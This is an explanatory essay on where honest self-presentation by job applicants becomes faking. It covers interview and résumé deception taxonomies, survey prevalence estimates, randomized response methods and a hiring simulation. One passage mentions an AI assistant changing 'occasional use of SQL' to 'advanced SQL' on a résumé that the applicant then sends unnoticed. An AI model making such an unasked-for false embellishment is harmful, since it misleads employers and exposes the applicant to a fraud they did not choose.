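# Where helping users present themselves well becomes helping them deceive

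## What is the difference between presenting yourself well and faking?

Impression management is any attempt to influence how other people see you. Job applicants do it often, such as when they choose which project goes at the top of a résumé, rehearse an answer about their weaknesses, or wear a good jacket. Much of this is honest. Psychologists call the dishonest part faking, which means deliberately distorting answers or claims to do better in selection. Many applicants now ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude for help, and a request to "make this sound stronger" can lead to either an honest improvement or faking. Researchers in industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work, have tried to define the difference precisely, but they still disagree about some quite ordinary cases.

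### How employers choose

*Assessing Intentional Resume Deception* (Henle, Dineen and Duffy, 2017) describes résumé screening as almost universally the first step in hiring. The interview comes next. Organizations use interviews more than any other selection tool, and applicants accept them most readily, according to *Prepared to fake?* (Schudlik, Reinhard and Müller, 2020). Some employers add a personality test, typically a questionnaire on which applicants rate how well statements such as "I finish what I start" describe them.

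Two kinds of validity matter for judging any of these. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) gives the example of a company that uses a conscientiousness test to hire wedding consultants. The test has construct validity if it measures conscientiousness, so that people who see themselves as conscientious score higher than people who don't. Its criterion-related validity is how strongly scores correlate with later job performance, which here means how well the consultants plan weddings. A test can have one kind of validity without the other. If ambitious people happen to plan good weddings, a test that actually measured ambition could predict who would be a good wedding planner, but it would still be a bad test of conscientiousness.

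A third term is the selection ratio, the share of applicants who get hired. An employer who hires 5 of 100 applicants has a selection ratio of 0.05. When the ratio is that low, only the top-ranked applicants get hired, and a few extra points on a score can decide who they are.

Applicants can do some things to look good without changing how they rank against each other. Levashina and Campion (2006), in *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview*, give the example of clothes. People dress better for an interview than they will on an ordinary workday, but every candidate knows the norm and every interviewer expects it, so nobody gains an advantage. Levashina and Campion argue that exaggerating past responsibilities does affect the ranking, because some candidates exaggerate much more than others and the interviewer can't tell how much to discount each answer.

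### Honest impression management, faking and self-deception

For a long time, two groups of researchers used the term "impression management" differently. Personality psychologists divided flattering self-description into self-deception, where people believe the flattering things they report about themselves, and impression management, where they distort on purpose. In this usage, impression management meant faking. Researchers on behavior in organizations used the term more broadly, for any conscious or unconscious attempt to influence images during an interaction, whether or not it was honest.

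*Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2007) defines interview faking as deceptive impression management, or "conscious distortions of answers to the interview questions" made to get a better score or otherwise create a favorable impression. This definition combines one distinction from each tradition, so an applicant is faking only if she distorts her answers and knows she is doing it.

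Suppose Joan is applying for a job as an analyst. She once led a three-person project for four months, and she occasionally uses SQL, the standard language for querying databases. If she brings up the project early in the interview and explains clearly what she did, that is honest impression management. If she says she led it for a year, she is faking. Now suppose she has spent years among colleagues who know no SQL, has come to think she is rather good at it, and tells the interviewer so. Her claim is untrue, but she is not faking, because she has deceived herself into believing it.

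Levashina and Campion tested this separation on 156 students who were on the job market. The students filled in a standard questionnaire that scores impression management (in the narrow, deceptive sense) and self-deception separately, and at the end of the semester they reported how much they had faked in interviews. Faking correlated at .28 with impression management and at .12 with self-deception, and the second figure is not significantly different from zero in a sample of that size. These results fit the definition, but they support it less than they appear to. People can only report faking they are aware of, so a self-report study would tend to find little connection between faking and self-deception whether or not one exists.

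According to Schudlik and colleagues, Bourdage, Roulin and Tarraf (2018), in *I (might be) just that good*, later built a separate scale for honest impression management. It covers self-promotion that matches the applicant's actual skills and experience. Honest and deceptive self-promotion have the same aim and often the same tone. They can also appear in the same answer, since an applicant may start with an accurate description and then embellish it.

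### Eleven ways to fake an interview

Levashina and Campion's list of faking behaviors has become the usual reference point for interviews. They built it from research on influence and impression management, popular books of interview advice (including any tips on how to fake successfully without lying), and interviews with 35 job seekers. Thirty were first-year MBA students seeking internships, who had each had about six recent interviews, and five were doctoral students who had each had about seven.

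This produced 125 behaviors. Judges and coders threw out those that were unclear or that they could not agree how to classify, and the researchers turned the remaining 64 into survey items. They had sorted the behaviors by purpose into three groups: creating the image of a good candidate, protecting that image, and winning the interviewer's favor. They then asked 260 final-year undergraduates how far they had done each thing in their own interviews, on a scale from 1 (to no extent) to 5 (to a very great extent). Finally, they ran a factor analysis, which finds items that rise and fall together across respondents. It produced four factors instead of the three they had expected, because image creation split into a slight and an extensive form. The full scheme has eleven behaviors under these four factors.

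Slight image creation stays near the truth. Embellishing is overstating an answer beyond any reasonable description of the facts. Joan says she used to run projects in her old department, when there was only one. Tailoring is adapting answers to fit the job. After the interviewer mentions that the job involves a lot of client contact, Joan describes her purely internal project as work for clients. Fit enhancing is mostly about values and attitudes. Joan likes to work alone, but she has read that the company prizes teamwork, so she says she looks for teamwork in an employer.

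With extensive image creation, the applicant begins to make things up. Constructing means building a story out of parts of real experiences. Asked about a conflict she resolved, Joan combines two small disagreements from different jobs into one big one with a happy ending. Inventing means making up a claim from nothing, as when she reports that her project cut costs by 15 percent, though nobody ever measured the costs. Borrowing means taking over someone else's experience. A colleague once spent a weekend rescuing a corrupted database, and Joan tells the story as if she had done it herself.

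Image protection is defensive. Joan is omitting if the interviewer asks her directly why she left a job and she mentions the long commute, which did bother her, but not her dismissal. She is masking if she plans to leave for graduate school within the year and hides this when asked about her plans. Distancing means separating oneself from a bad event, as Joan does if the dismissal comes up and she blames her manager for something she knows was her own fault.

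The last factor, ingratiation, is trying to be liked. One form is opinion conforming, as when the interviewer complains that remote work has ruined productivity and Joan warmly agrees, though she thinks the opposite. Another is interviewer or organization enhancing, which is insincere praise, as when Joan compliments the company's app even though she found it clumsy.

A second survey, of 589 students, supported this structure. Levashina and Campion compared several models on an index of fit where values above .90 count as good. The model with four factors and eleven behaviors under one general tendency to fake scored about .92, while a model with faking as a single undivided factor scored .58. Labeling applicants simply as "fakers" or not is therefore misleading, because someone who flatters the interviewer may never borrow a colleague's story.

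The boundary between slight and extensive, though, was drawn statistically. The researchers grouped items that the same people tended to report, then read the groups and saw that one was closer to lying. Some items are milder than their group. The inventing group includes claiming skills one does not have, but also stretching the truth to give a good answer and telling some "little white lies". Students admitted to stretching the truth more (an average of 2.20 on the five-point scale) than to claiming skills they lacked (1.48). The highest average of any item, 3.14, was for laughing at the interviewer's jokes when they were not funny. That is faking by the definition, but a count of "applicants who fake" that includes it is not a count of applicants who lie about their work.

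### Four ways to fake a personality test

An applicant has less room to tell stories on a personality test. She ticks boxes, and a ticked box looks the same whatever she was thinking. Griffith, Lee and colleagues proposed four types of faking on these tests in *First Dates and Little White Lies* (2011), and Tett and Simonet describe them in some detail. All four can be illustrated with the same answer, "strongly agree", to the statement "I finish what I start".

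In fraudulent faking, Joan believes that she habitually drops things halfway, but she thinks of the certificate and ticks "strongly agree" anyway. She has answered the opposite of what she believes about herself, which Griffith and colleagues regard as lying or cheating. In exaggeration, she thinks the statement is more or less true of her and moves her answer up a notch. In reactive responding, she doesn't consult her opinion of herself. She assumes an employer will want analysts who finish things and ticks the box that fits. Self-presentation also starts from an image, but the image is the reputation Joan means to have at work. She intends her colleagues to know her as someone who finishes things, and she will act that way once she is there.

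Reactive responding is not obviously dishonest, since Joan has not contradicted any belief about herself. Tett and Simonet distinguish intending to misdescribe oneself from intending not to go along with the purpose of the test, which is to find out what applicants are like so as to match them to jobs. The reactive responder intends only the second, but Tett and Simonet still count it as faking because it defeats the employer's good-faith attempt to find a fit. They adopt Griffith and colleagues' definition of faking as intentional response behavior "aimed at exerting a positive influence on the hiring decision". This definition doesn't require the answer to be untrue, so read literally it would include an applicant who answers accurately because she expects accuracy to get her hired. Levashina and Campion's definition, which explicitly includes distortion, is safer for deciding whether a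 particular claim is honest.

The four types also blur the line between faking and self-deception, because Griffith and colleagues allow exaggeration to be intentional or unintentional. Tett and Simonet exclude unintentional exaggeration from faking because they see it as closer to self-deception. This seems right, since otherwise people who sincerely overrate themselves would count as faking.

More recent work suggests that four types are too few. In *Faking in Self-Report Personality Scales*, Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler (2025) analyzed 533 written accounts of how people faked a high or low score when told to. They found 22 general behaviors and 13 more specific ones, including playing a role, taking steps to avoid detection, and combining several methods at once. Because participants were following instructions in imaginary hiring scenarios, the list is better evidence of what people can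 think of doing when told to fake than of what applicants do unprompted. In *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026) cite a simpler distinction from earlier research between test-takers who weigh their actual personality against an ideal applicant's and those who consider only the ideal. The second group seems much like Griffith and colleagues' reactive responders.

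### Where the schemes disagree

Career advisers routinely tell applicants to tailor their applications, but Levashina and Campion list tailoring as a form of faking. This conflict is partly a matter of wording. They briefly define tailoring as modifying or adapting answers to fit the job, which would include an applicant who has two true stories and picks the more relevant one. Their survey items are narrower. In five of the six, the applicant distorts something, and in the sixth she fabricates. Someone who had only chosen the better true story would have had little reason to tick them.

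Levashina and Campion argue in the earlier paper that candidates fake to close the gap between what they think they can offer and what the job requires, which gives us a useful test. If the job calls for leadership and Joan moves her project to the top of the page, she is showing the employer how much leadership experience she has, not hiding a gap. She would be hiding one if the job called for client experience and she described an internal project as client work. Ordinary people seem to find the cases in between hard to classify. When Henle and colleagues developed a survey of résumé fraud, they had 120 students rate 47 possible items against definitions of making things up, exaggerating and leaving things out. The ratings matched the researchers' expectations for all but four items. Two of those four were distorting your qualifications to match the ones the job requires and keeping information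 vague so that nobody could easily verify it.

Omission is harder to judge, because how wrong it is depends on what the other person has asked. Several of Levashina and Campion's items include the condition "when asked directly", and an applicant who dodges a direct question about why she left a job is plainly concealing something. Other items have no such condition. Trying to avoid discussing one's lack of skills also counts as image protection, though very few applicants are eager to discuss it. On a personality test, by contrast, there is hardly anything to omit, since everyone is asked every question. Griffith and colleagues' scheme therefore has no separate type for omission and treats playing down a weakness as exaggeration.

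A résumé doesn't respond to direct questions, and the applicant selects everything in it. Henle and colleagues judge omissions by relevance. They count it as fraud to intentionally leave out relevant information, such as a job from which the applicant was fired for misconduct, or employment dates that would reveal a large gap. They don't count it as fraud to leave out something immaterial, such as an irrelevant short-term job. This criterion is sensible, but relevance can be hard to judge, and the applicant who decides what is relevant has an interest in the answer.

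The deepest disagreement is about answering as the ideal employee would. Levashina and Campion's earlier paper gives an example taken from other researchers. Suppose a questionnaire includes the question, "Can you handle seeing someone suffer?" Someone who wants to look good in general will answer no, but someone who wants a nursing job will answer yes. Levashina and Campion propose that applicants fake by trying to look like the ideal person for the job. On their view, an applicant who can't bear to see suffering but answers yes because nurses should has distorted her answer. Tett and Simonet would agree, and would say the same of an applicant who answers yes without considering whether she could bear it.

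Socioanalytic theory holds that people are always presenting an identity to others, and that a test is one more occasion for it. Tett and Simonet explain that on a strict version of the theory, faking does not exist, because there is no real self to check the answer against. They nonetheless treat self-presentation as a type of faking, partly so that they can compare the two positions. Whether or not the theory is right about traits, it does little to excuse a false claim on a résumé. Whether Joan finished the certificate is a matter of fact, even though there may be no fact about whether she is "really" a person who finishes things.

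The dissertation *Would-Do, Could-Do, and Should-Do* describes another borderline case, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the schemes. Some applicants answer with the level of a trait they are capable of reaching rather than their usual level. Someone who tends to run late might rate himself as dependable because he can be on time when it matters. Levashina and Campion originally listed a similar behavior under embellishing, using examples of one's best performance to answer questions about everyday performance, but they dropped it for statistical reasons. They also recommend that candidates promote themselves by presenting their best experiences. These positions are compatible because whether a best example misleads depends on the question. It is an honest answer to "Tell me about a success" but a misleading one to "What is a normal week like?"

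### One résumé in six versions

Henle and colleagues use three categories for résumés: fabrication, embellishment and omission. Fabrication is making a claim that has no basis, such as listing a degree the applicant never earned. Embellishment is overstating something real, such as job duties or involvement in an important project. Using these categories, we can place six versions of Joan's résumé on a rough scale from honest to invented.

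| Version | What the résumé contains | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Led a three-person project for four months. Occasional use of SQL. Certificate in data analysis begun, not completed." All jobs, with dates. | Honest, with almost no impression management |
| Polished | The project comes first, with a clear account of what it delivered. "SQL (basic queries)." No certificate. All jobs, with dates. | Honest impression management |
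| Suggestive | "Project lead, 2023–2024", for four months from November to February. "Studied for a certificate in data analysis." | Disputed: each statement is true, the impression is false |
| Trimmed | Like the polished version, but without the job that ended in dismissal, and with years in place of months so that the gap does not show. | Omission |
| Embellished | "Managed a team for a year. Advanced SQL." | Embellishment |
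| Invented | "Certificate in data analysis, 2024." | Invention |

Most people want help with the step from plain to polished, and none of the definitions here counts it as faking. Leaving out the unfinished certificate is harmless because a reader who sees no certificate will correctly conclude that Joan has none.

In the suggestive version, Joan writes nothing false, but she may still be committing résumé fraud, which Henle and colleagues define as intentional misrepresentation meant to look better than is accurate. She meets that definition if she chose "2023–2024" so that the reader would think of a year or more, but not if she always writes dates that way without thinking about it. Nobody can tell which is the case from the résumé alone.

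The embellished version is false, but an employer would struggle to prove it. Henle and colleagues point out that an applicant's level of involvement in a project is hard to confirm, so organizations have to take it at face value. A certificate is easier to check because the body that issues it can usually confirm whether the applicant earned it. The last version counts as invention, though that may seem harsh given that Joan took half the course. Levashina and Campion consider nearly the same case, a candidate who claims a master's degree after taking the classes without graduating, and they call it lying. Half a course justifies listing "some coursework" but not the certificate, since a person can't partly hold a credential.

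The trimmed version does not really belong on the line, because omission is better seen as a separate practice than as a mild form of lying. Henle and colleagues tested how the three categories relate in a sample of 176 students with job-search experience. Treating all three as separate fitted the data very well (.98 on the same index of fit as before). Combining invention with embellishment fitted noticeably worse (.92), and combining embellishment with omission as minor liberties with the truth, as common sense might suggest, fitted worst (.81). To a fair extent, the people who leave things out are not the people who embellish. How serious the omission is in Joan's case depends on why the employer dismissed her and what job she now wants.

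All six placements also assume Joan knows what her résumé contains and what is wrong with it. Henle and colleagues list poor advice from placement services among the innocent causes of a false résumé, alongside honest mistakes and forgetting. If an adviser or an AI assistant changes "occasional use of SQL" to "advanced SQL" and Joan sends the résumé without noticing, the employer receives a false claim, as in the embellished version, but by the definitions above Joan has not faked anything.

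## How common is applicant faking?

Published estimates of how many applicants fake range from under 4 percent to over 99 percent. The low figure is the share of American workers who admitted putting false experience or qualifications on a résumé in the past year. The high figure is the share of students who reported any faking on a long list of interview behaviors that included laughing at unfunny jokes. Both could be accurate, because estimates depend on what researchers count as faking and whom they ask.

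### Interviews

The most cited figures come from a questionnaire in which Levashina and Campion asked students how far they had done each of 54 things. In their summary, over 90 percent of undergraduate candidates fake in interviews, and 28 to 75 percent do things closer to lying. One group of students answered about all the job interviews they had ever had, a second about a single real interview within 24 hours of it, and a third about a practice interview in a careers course.

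| Behavior | All past interviews (589 students) | One real interview (85 students) | Practice interview (151 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slight image creation** | 99% | 95% | 85% |
| Embellishing | 96% | 86% | 72% |
| Tailoring | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Fit enhancing | 95% | 91% | not asked |
| **Extensive image creation** | 92% | 80% | 65% |
| Constructing | 71% | 64% | 52% |
| Inventing | 88% | 75% | 58% |
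| Borrowing | 43% | 34% | 28% |
| **Image protection** | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Omitting | 85% | 74% | 79% |
| Masking | 84% | 82% | 60% |
| Distancing | 75% | 59% | 60% |
| **Ingratiation** | 99% | 95% | 77% |
| Opinion conforming | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Interviewer or organization enhancing | 97% | 92% | not asked |
| **Any faking** | 99% | 99% | 93% |

The bar for counting as a faker is very low. A student apparently qualifies by answering anything above "to no extent", the lowest of the five points on the scale, on a single item. In the largest group, 88 percent count as having invented something, yet the average score for inventing was 1.82, below "to a little extent". The final questionnaire also has seven items for inventing and only three for borrowing, so students had more than twice as many chances to count as inventors. That may explain some of the difference between 88 percent for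 inventing and 43 percent for borrowing.

The ends of the 28 to 75 percent range are rates for two different behaviors in two different settings. 28 percent is the rate of borrowing other people's experiences in a practice interview, and 75 percent is the rate of inventing in a real one. The range therefore doesn't represent uncertainty about the share of candidates who lie. It leaves out the 88 percent who admitted inventing at some point across all their interviews. It also understates how many candidates did at least one of the three things closest to lying, which was 80 percent in the real interviews. But white lies count as inventing, so many of that 80 percent may have done nothing worse.

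Later writers have repeated the range in simplified form. Serota et al. (2010), writing about how often people lie in general, report it as the share of job interviews that involve actual lies, though they warn that the line between impression management and outright lies is often blurred.

Rates fall from left to right across most of the table. The first drop is unsurprising, because people recalling several interviews have had more opportunities to fake than people describing one. Levashina and Campion suggest that rates were lower in the practice interviews because the students had less to gain, with no job at stake, and because the interviews were structured. A structured interview follows a fixed set of questions, which may leave less room to fake.

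Another approach is to count lies. *Looking Good and Lying to Do It* (Weiss and Feldman, 2006) found that 81 percent of participants lied at least once in a 15-minute interview, and that the average was 2.19 lies. If that average includes the people who told none, those who lied told about 2.7 each. A count is more informative than a yes-or-no rate because it shows roughly how much people lie, but it gives an invented job the same weight as a polite fib.

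*A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020) concludes that most applicants fake "at least to some degree". The studies above support this conclusion, but they don't show that most applicants make up jobs or qualifications, which many people will picture when they hear that 90 percent of candidates fake.

### Personality tests

Researchers usually look for faking on personality tests by comparing two scores from the same person. Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, contacted people who had taken a personality test when applying for a job and asked them to retake it and answer honestly. Between 30 and 50 percent had raised their scores as applicants, depending on the confidence interval used, which determines how large a difference is attributed to chance.

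The reason for allowing for chance is that scores wobble. If Joan took the same test honestly on two different days, she would probably get two slightly different results. Suppose that scores on the test have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.80, which means that 80 percent of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people and the other 20 percent is noise. The typical error in a single score is then

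10 × √(1 − 0.80) ≈ 4.5 points.

Comparing two scores brings in two such errors. They partly cancel out, so the typical error in the difference, called its standard error, is

4.5 × √2 ≈ 6.3 points.

Now suppose Joan scored 58 as an applicant and 50 under honest instructions, a difference of 8 points. If any rise of more than one standard error, or 6.3 points, counts as faking, she counts as a faker. If the rule requires 95 percent confidence, the rise has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 12.4 points, and she counts as honest.

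Neither rule gives the true share of fakers. With normally distributed errors, about 16 percent of people who answered honestly both times would still show a rise of more than one standard error. If that rule caught every faker and classified 50 percent of a group as fakers, the real share would be about 40 percent, because the other 60 percent would supply nearly 10 points of false alarms. The stricter rule misclassifies only 2.5 percent of honest people, but it would catch only about one in four of the applicants who had deliberately added 8 points to their scores. The range of 30 to 50 percent therefore shows how much the estimate depends on the rule, and the true share could lie outside it.

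The method also assumes that people are honest the second time. An applicant who exaggerated to get a job may not want to reveal that to researchers a few months later, even if they promise there will be no consequences. If she exaggerates again, the difference between her two sets of answers shrinks and she looks honest.

*Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) combined 20 studies that tested the same people once as applicants and once when little was at stake. Applicants' average scores were moderately higher. The difference was larger in studies that tested people as applicants first, as Griffith and his co-authors did, so their rates may be higher than the opposite order would have produced. One possible explanation is that people who have already answered honestly feel some pull to repeat those answers when they apply.

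An average difference is good evidence that applicants as a group describe themselves more favorably, but we can't tell from it how many of them do. An average rise of 4 points could mean that everyone added 4, or that half the applicants added 8 and the rest answered honestly.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from rejected applicants who took the same test again. *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection* (Hogan, Barrett and Hogan, 2007) studied more than 5,000 people who reapplied to an employer six months after it turned them down. They had an obvious reason to try to look better the second time, yet no more than about 5 percent improved their score on any given scale, and scores went down about as often as they went up. Hogan and colleagues took this as a sign that faking is not much of a problem in real hiring.

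Critics reply that both scores may have been faked. Joan wanted the job on both occasions, so if she gave the ideal employee's answers in March and again in September, her score would hardly change. This reply seems right about prevalence. The study is good evidence that rejection doesn't lead people to fake much more than before, but it has no honest score for comparison, so it can't show how much they were faking to begin with. Hu and Connelly's 20 studies do include a low-stakes score, so they are better evidence of prevalence, provided people are reasonably honest when little is at stake.

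### Letting dice protect the person who confesses

One weakness of surveys about faking is that someone who would lie to an employer might also lie to a researcher. Promising anonymity helps only if respondents believe the promise. The randomized response technique gives them a reason to believe it, because even a researcher with the completed form can't tell what any one person did.

König, Langer and colleagues (2020), in *Economic Predictors of Differences in Interview Faking Between Countries*, used it with students and recent graduates, most of whom rolled dice while filling in a questionnaire about their latest job application. For each statement, such as "I exaggerated my skills to my benefit", anyone who rolled a 1 or a 2 had to mark "true" regardless of what they had done, while anyone who rolled higher had to answer truthfully. A "true" answer could therefore be either an admission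 or the result of a low roll.

The researchers can still estimate the rate for the group because they know how the dice behave. If p is the share of people who did the thing, then the share who mark "true" should be

1/3 + 2/3 × p.

Suppose 50 out of 100 people mark "true". About 33 of them did so because of the dice. The other 17 come from the 67 people who had to answer truthfully, so p is about 25 percent.

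König and colleagues compiled results for 3,839 people in 20 countries. Their American figures come from an earlier study by Donovan, Dwight and Hurtz (2003), which used a random list of ones and zeros in place of dice. Of 221 American students, an estimated 62 percent had played down their negative attributes, 56 percent had exaggerated their positive ones, and 45 percent had exaggerated their work experience. Invention was much less common, with 23 percent having claimed experience they did not have and 17 percent having "outright fabricated or made up information" about themselves.

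With a method that made it safer to confess, 17 percent admitted outright fabrication, while 75 percent or more of Levashina and Campion's students admitted inventing something without that protection. The safer method should have produced more confessions. The samples differ, but the wording is probably the main reason. Few people would call a small exaggeration outright fabrication, but "I stretched the truth to give a good answer" describes it well. When Levashina and Campion asked an earlier group of students about claiming work experience they did not have, the average answer was only 1.38 out of 5, which also suggests that only a minority did so.

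The dice method can underestimate faking, because some innocent people are reluctant to mark "true" even when their roll requires it, and each refusal lowers the estimate. If fewer than a third of a group mark "true", the formula gives an impossible negative rate. The estimated rate of outright fabrication is zero in nine of the 20 countries, including Germany and New Zealand. It seems unlikely that nobody in those samples had ever made anything up, so refusals may have lowered some of these estimates. König and colleagues excluded people who admitted not fully following the instructions, which in Georgia removed 202 people and left a final sample of 232. Others may have ignored the instructions without admitting it.

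Because the technique works only for groups, it also can't show who did several of these things or how many people did at least one. So there is no dice-based figure to compare with the claim that over 90 percent of candidates fake.

### Résumés

Some of the dice statements cover anything an applicant did "when applying for the job", which could include the résumé. The most careful academic figures on résumés come from Henle and colleagues, who surveyed two groups of American business students and 262 working adults who had found a job in the previous six months. Averaged over the three groups, 72 percent had embellished their résumés, 61 percent had omitted something relevant, and 31 percent had invented something.

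All three rates include anyone who misrepresented themselves "to at least some extent" on a seven-point scale, so here too even slight misrepresentation counts. Among the students who answered the final version of the questionnaire, the average score for invention was 1.22, where 1 means "not at all". Almost a third of them had invented something, but few can have done it extensively. The questions covered only intentional misrepresentation, whereas checks of résumés against records also pick up honest mistakes. Henle and colleagues cite staffing firms that reported errors in 55 percent of the résumés they screened.

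They also retell a story in which applicants' lies were evident without a confession. In the early 1990s, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey advertised for an electrician with experience of the Sontag connector, a device that does not exist. It received 170 résumés from people who said they were familiar with it. Of these, 55 claimed to be certified or licensed to use it, and about half of that group claimed at least ten years of experience. These applicants clearly invented their experience, but the story doesn't give a rate of faking. The advertisement presumably put off honest electricians who had never heard of the connector, and nobody knows how many there were.

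Most of the numbers in the news come from companies that do business with job seekers or employers. In July 2026 the résumé company resume.io published a survey of 600 American professionals. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Survey* (2026), 21.5 percent had lied on a résumé in the past year. That figure includes people who had not looked for a job and may not have written a résumé. Among those who had job-hunted, 38.9 percent admitted "bending the truth". Only 3.8 percent of all respondents had claimed experience or qualifications they did not have.

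Four months earlier, GCheck, a company that sells background checks, had published a far higher figure. In its survey of 1,500 recent job seekers, *93% of Job Seekers Lie During the Hiring Process* (2026), 93 percent admitted "embellishing or lying" to appear more qualified. The question covered the whole hiring process, and many of the 93 percent may only have embellished, despite the word "lie" in the title. Individual behaviors were less common. For example, 61 percent had exaggerated their expertise, 47 percent had made up stories in interviews and 45 percent had adjusted employment dates to hide gaps.

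Older surveys by résumé companies disagree just as much. Fortune (2023) reported a ResumeLab survey of over 1,900 American workers in which 70 percent admitted to having lied on a résumé. *44% Of Americans Admit To Lying During The Hiring Process* (Ascott, 2025) describes a Resume Builder survey of 2,000 job seekers from early 2025 in which 24 percent admitted to it. The gap is even wider for cover letters, on which 76 percent admitted lying in ResumeLab's survey and 6 percent in Resume Builder's. Applicants can't have become that much more honest in less than a year and a half, so the difference must come largely from the questions or the samples.

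| What people admitted | Who answered | Source | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embellishing or lying at any stage of hiring | Recent job seekers | GCheck (sells background checks) | 93% |
| Embellishing a résumé to some extent in a job search | Students and recently hired adults | Henle and colleagues (academic) | 72% |
| Lying on a résumé | Workers | ResumeLab (résumé company), in Fortune | 70% |
| Bending the truth on a résumé in the past year | Workers who had looked for a job that year | resume.io (résumé company), in CPA Practice Advisor | 39% |
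| Inventing something on a résumé to some extent in a job search | Students and recently hired adults | Henle and colleagues (academic) | 31% |
| Lying on a résumé | Job seekers | Resume Builder (résumé company), in Ascott | 24% |
| Lying on a résumé in the past year | All workers surveyed | resume.io (résumé company), in CPA Practice Advisor | 22% |
| Claiming experience or qualifications they lacked in the past year | All workers surveyed | resume.io (résumé company), in CPA Practice Advisor | 4% |

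GCheck has a clear interest in a high number because it sells verification, and its announcement recommends stronger verification. Résumé companies have a less obvious stake in whether the number is high or low, but a striking figure brings them publicity. This doesn't mean that anyone made up data, but the company chooses the question and the headline, and neither the GCheck announcement nor the report of the resume.io survey quotes the exact question.

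The report of the resume.io survey also shows signs of carelessness. It states that 61.1 percent of recent job seekers kept their résumés accurate, but then puts the share who kept them honest at 35.9 percent for women and 31.4 percent for men. If these figures describe the same people, they can't all be right, because an overall rate can't be higher than the rates for both men and women. The academic figures deserve more weight, even though they come from small samples, mostly of students.

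### Ability, willingness and opportunity

Some of the spread is real, because applicants fake more in some situations than others. In their earlier paper on interviews, Levashina and Campion propose that faking depends on whether candidates are able and willing to fake, and whether the situation gives them an opportunity. They expected structured interviews to give less opportunity, but thought some elements of structure might make faking worse.

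Their practice interviews supported this. Half the students answered questions about what they had done in the past, and the other half about what they would do in an imaginary situation. Some interviewers also asked follow-up questions such as "Could you please elaborate?" Average faking was somewhat higher with imaginary situations (1.83 on the five-point scale) than with past behavior (1.62), though the difference was negligible for extensive image creation. Follow-up questions increased faking of every kind, from an overall average of 1.52 to 1.91, although Levashina and Campion had expected them to discourage it. The students said afterwards that they took a follow-up as a hint about which answers mattered, not as an attempt to check their story. A study of interviews with many follow-ups will therefore tend to find more faking, even if its candidates are no less honest.

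Henle and colleagues asked the same people about faking in interviews and on résumés, using the same seven-point scale, and people reported more invention in interviews. Among students, invention averaged 1.82 in interviews and 1.22 on résumés. Among working adults, the averages were 1.97 and 1.57. Omission was about equally common in both. Henle and colleagues had predicted more faking on résumés, because applicants write them alone and can take as long as they like. The interview items may simply be milder, since the full list includes white lies. It may also matter, as Henle and colleagues point out, that a résumé leaves a written record, while a candidate can blame a false interview answer on a misunderstanding.

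Willingness to fake varies from person to person. Melchers and colleagues report that faking in interviews is related to how acceptable people think it is and to certain personality traits, including conscientiousness and honesty-humility (roughly, sincerity and fairness with others). Faking may also vary between countries. In König and colleagues' study, the estimated rate, averaged over the 11 statements, was 22 percent across all countries, but about 4 percent in Georgia and about 40 percent in China and the United States. They had expected more faking in poorer countries and in those with high unemployment, but found neither pattern. Faking did correlate with income inequality, at .53. One explanation they offer is that people have more to gain or lose from a job when the gap between rich and poor is larger. This explanation is still tentative, because the comparison included only 19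 countries and Georgia's low rate came from a sample in which so many people had not followed the instructions.

Faking also varied with age in the 2026 surveys. In the resume.io survey, 37.1 percent of Generation Z workers had lied on a résumé in the past year, compared with 3.7 percent of baby boomers. Part of that difference may be because fewer baby boomers needed a résumé that year. GCheck surveyed only recent job seekers and found a much smaller difference: 71 percent of Generation Z and 50 percent of baby boomers had exaggerated their expertise.

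The academic rates come mostly from students, so they may be too high for applicants in general if younger applicants do fake more. But Levashina and Campion note that some kinds of faking may be more common among people with more work experience, who have more to exaggerate or hide. Henle and colleagues' working adults, who were 32 on average, embellished a little less than the students (66 percent, compared with 73 and 76 percent in the two student groups) and invented slightly more (34 percent, compared with 27 and 31 percent).

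## Does faking make hiring worse?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether applicant faking matters, partly because they have been answering different questions. Some ask whether scores still correlate with job performance when applicants fake. Others ask whether employers hire different people as a result, or whether a test of conscientiousness still measures conscientiousness. The answers can be very different. In the example below, faking hardly changes the correlation, but fakers get most of the jobs.

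### A thousand applicants for a hundred jobs

Suppose 1,000 people take a conscientiousness test, and the employer hires the 100 with the highest scores. If everyone answers honestly, scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at 0.25 with later job performance, which has the same mean and standard deviation. Now suppose 400 applicants fake, and each adds one standard deviation to their score. Assume for now that the fakers are a random selection of the applicants, so on average they are as conscientious and as good at the job as the others.

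Faking adds variation to the scores that has nothing to do with performance. An amount that is 1 for 40 percent of people and 0 for the rest has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the variance of the scores rises from 1 to 1.24. The correlation with performance becomes

0.25 / √1.24 ≈ 0.22.

Faking makes the employer's results only slightly worse. With honest answers, the top tenth have an average score of about 1.75, so they perform 0.25 × 1.75 ≈ 0.44 standard deviations better than the average applicant. With faking, the people hired would have averaged about 1.56 if they had answered honestly, so they perform about 0.39 standard deviations better.

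Who gets the jobs changes much more. The cutoff rises from 1.28 to 1.84, because high scores are now more common. Only 3.3 percent of honest applicants reach 1.84. A faker needs an honest score of just 0.84, which 20 percent of them have. The employer therefore hires

600 × 0.033 ≈ 20 honest applicants and 400 × 0.20 ≈ 80 fakers.

If everyone had been honest, the employer would have hired 60 and 40. An honest applicant's chance of a job has dropped from 10 percent to about 3 percent. Joan, who answers honestly and scores 1.5, is in the top 7 percent for conscientiousness but doesn't get the job.

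The employer loses so little because the fakers who displace honest applicants are fairly similar to them. The 40 displaced applicants would have performed at 0.38 on average, and the 40 fakers who replace them perform at 0.26. A gap of 0.12 in 40 of the 100 jobs lowers the overall average by about 0.05.

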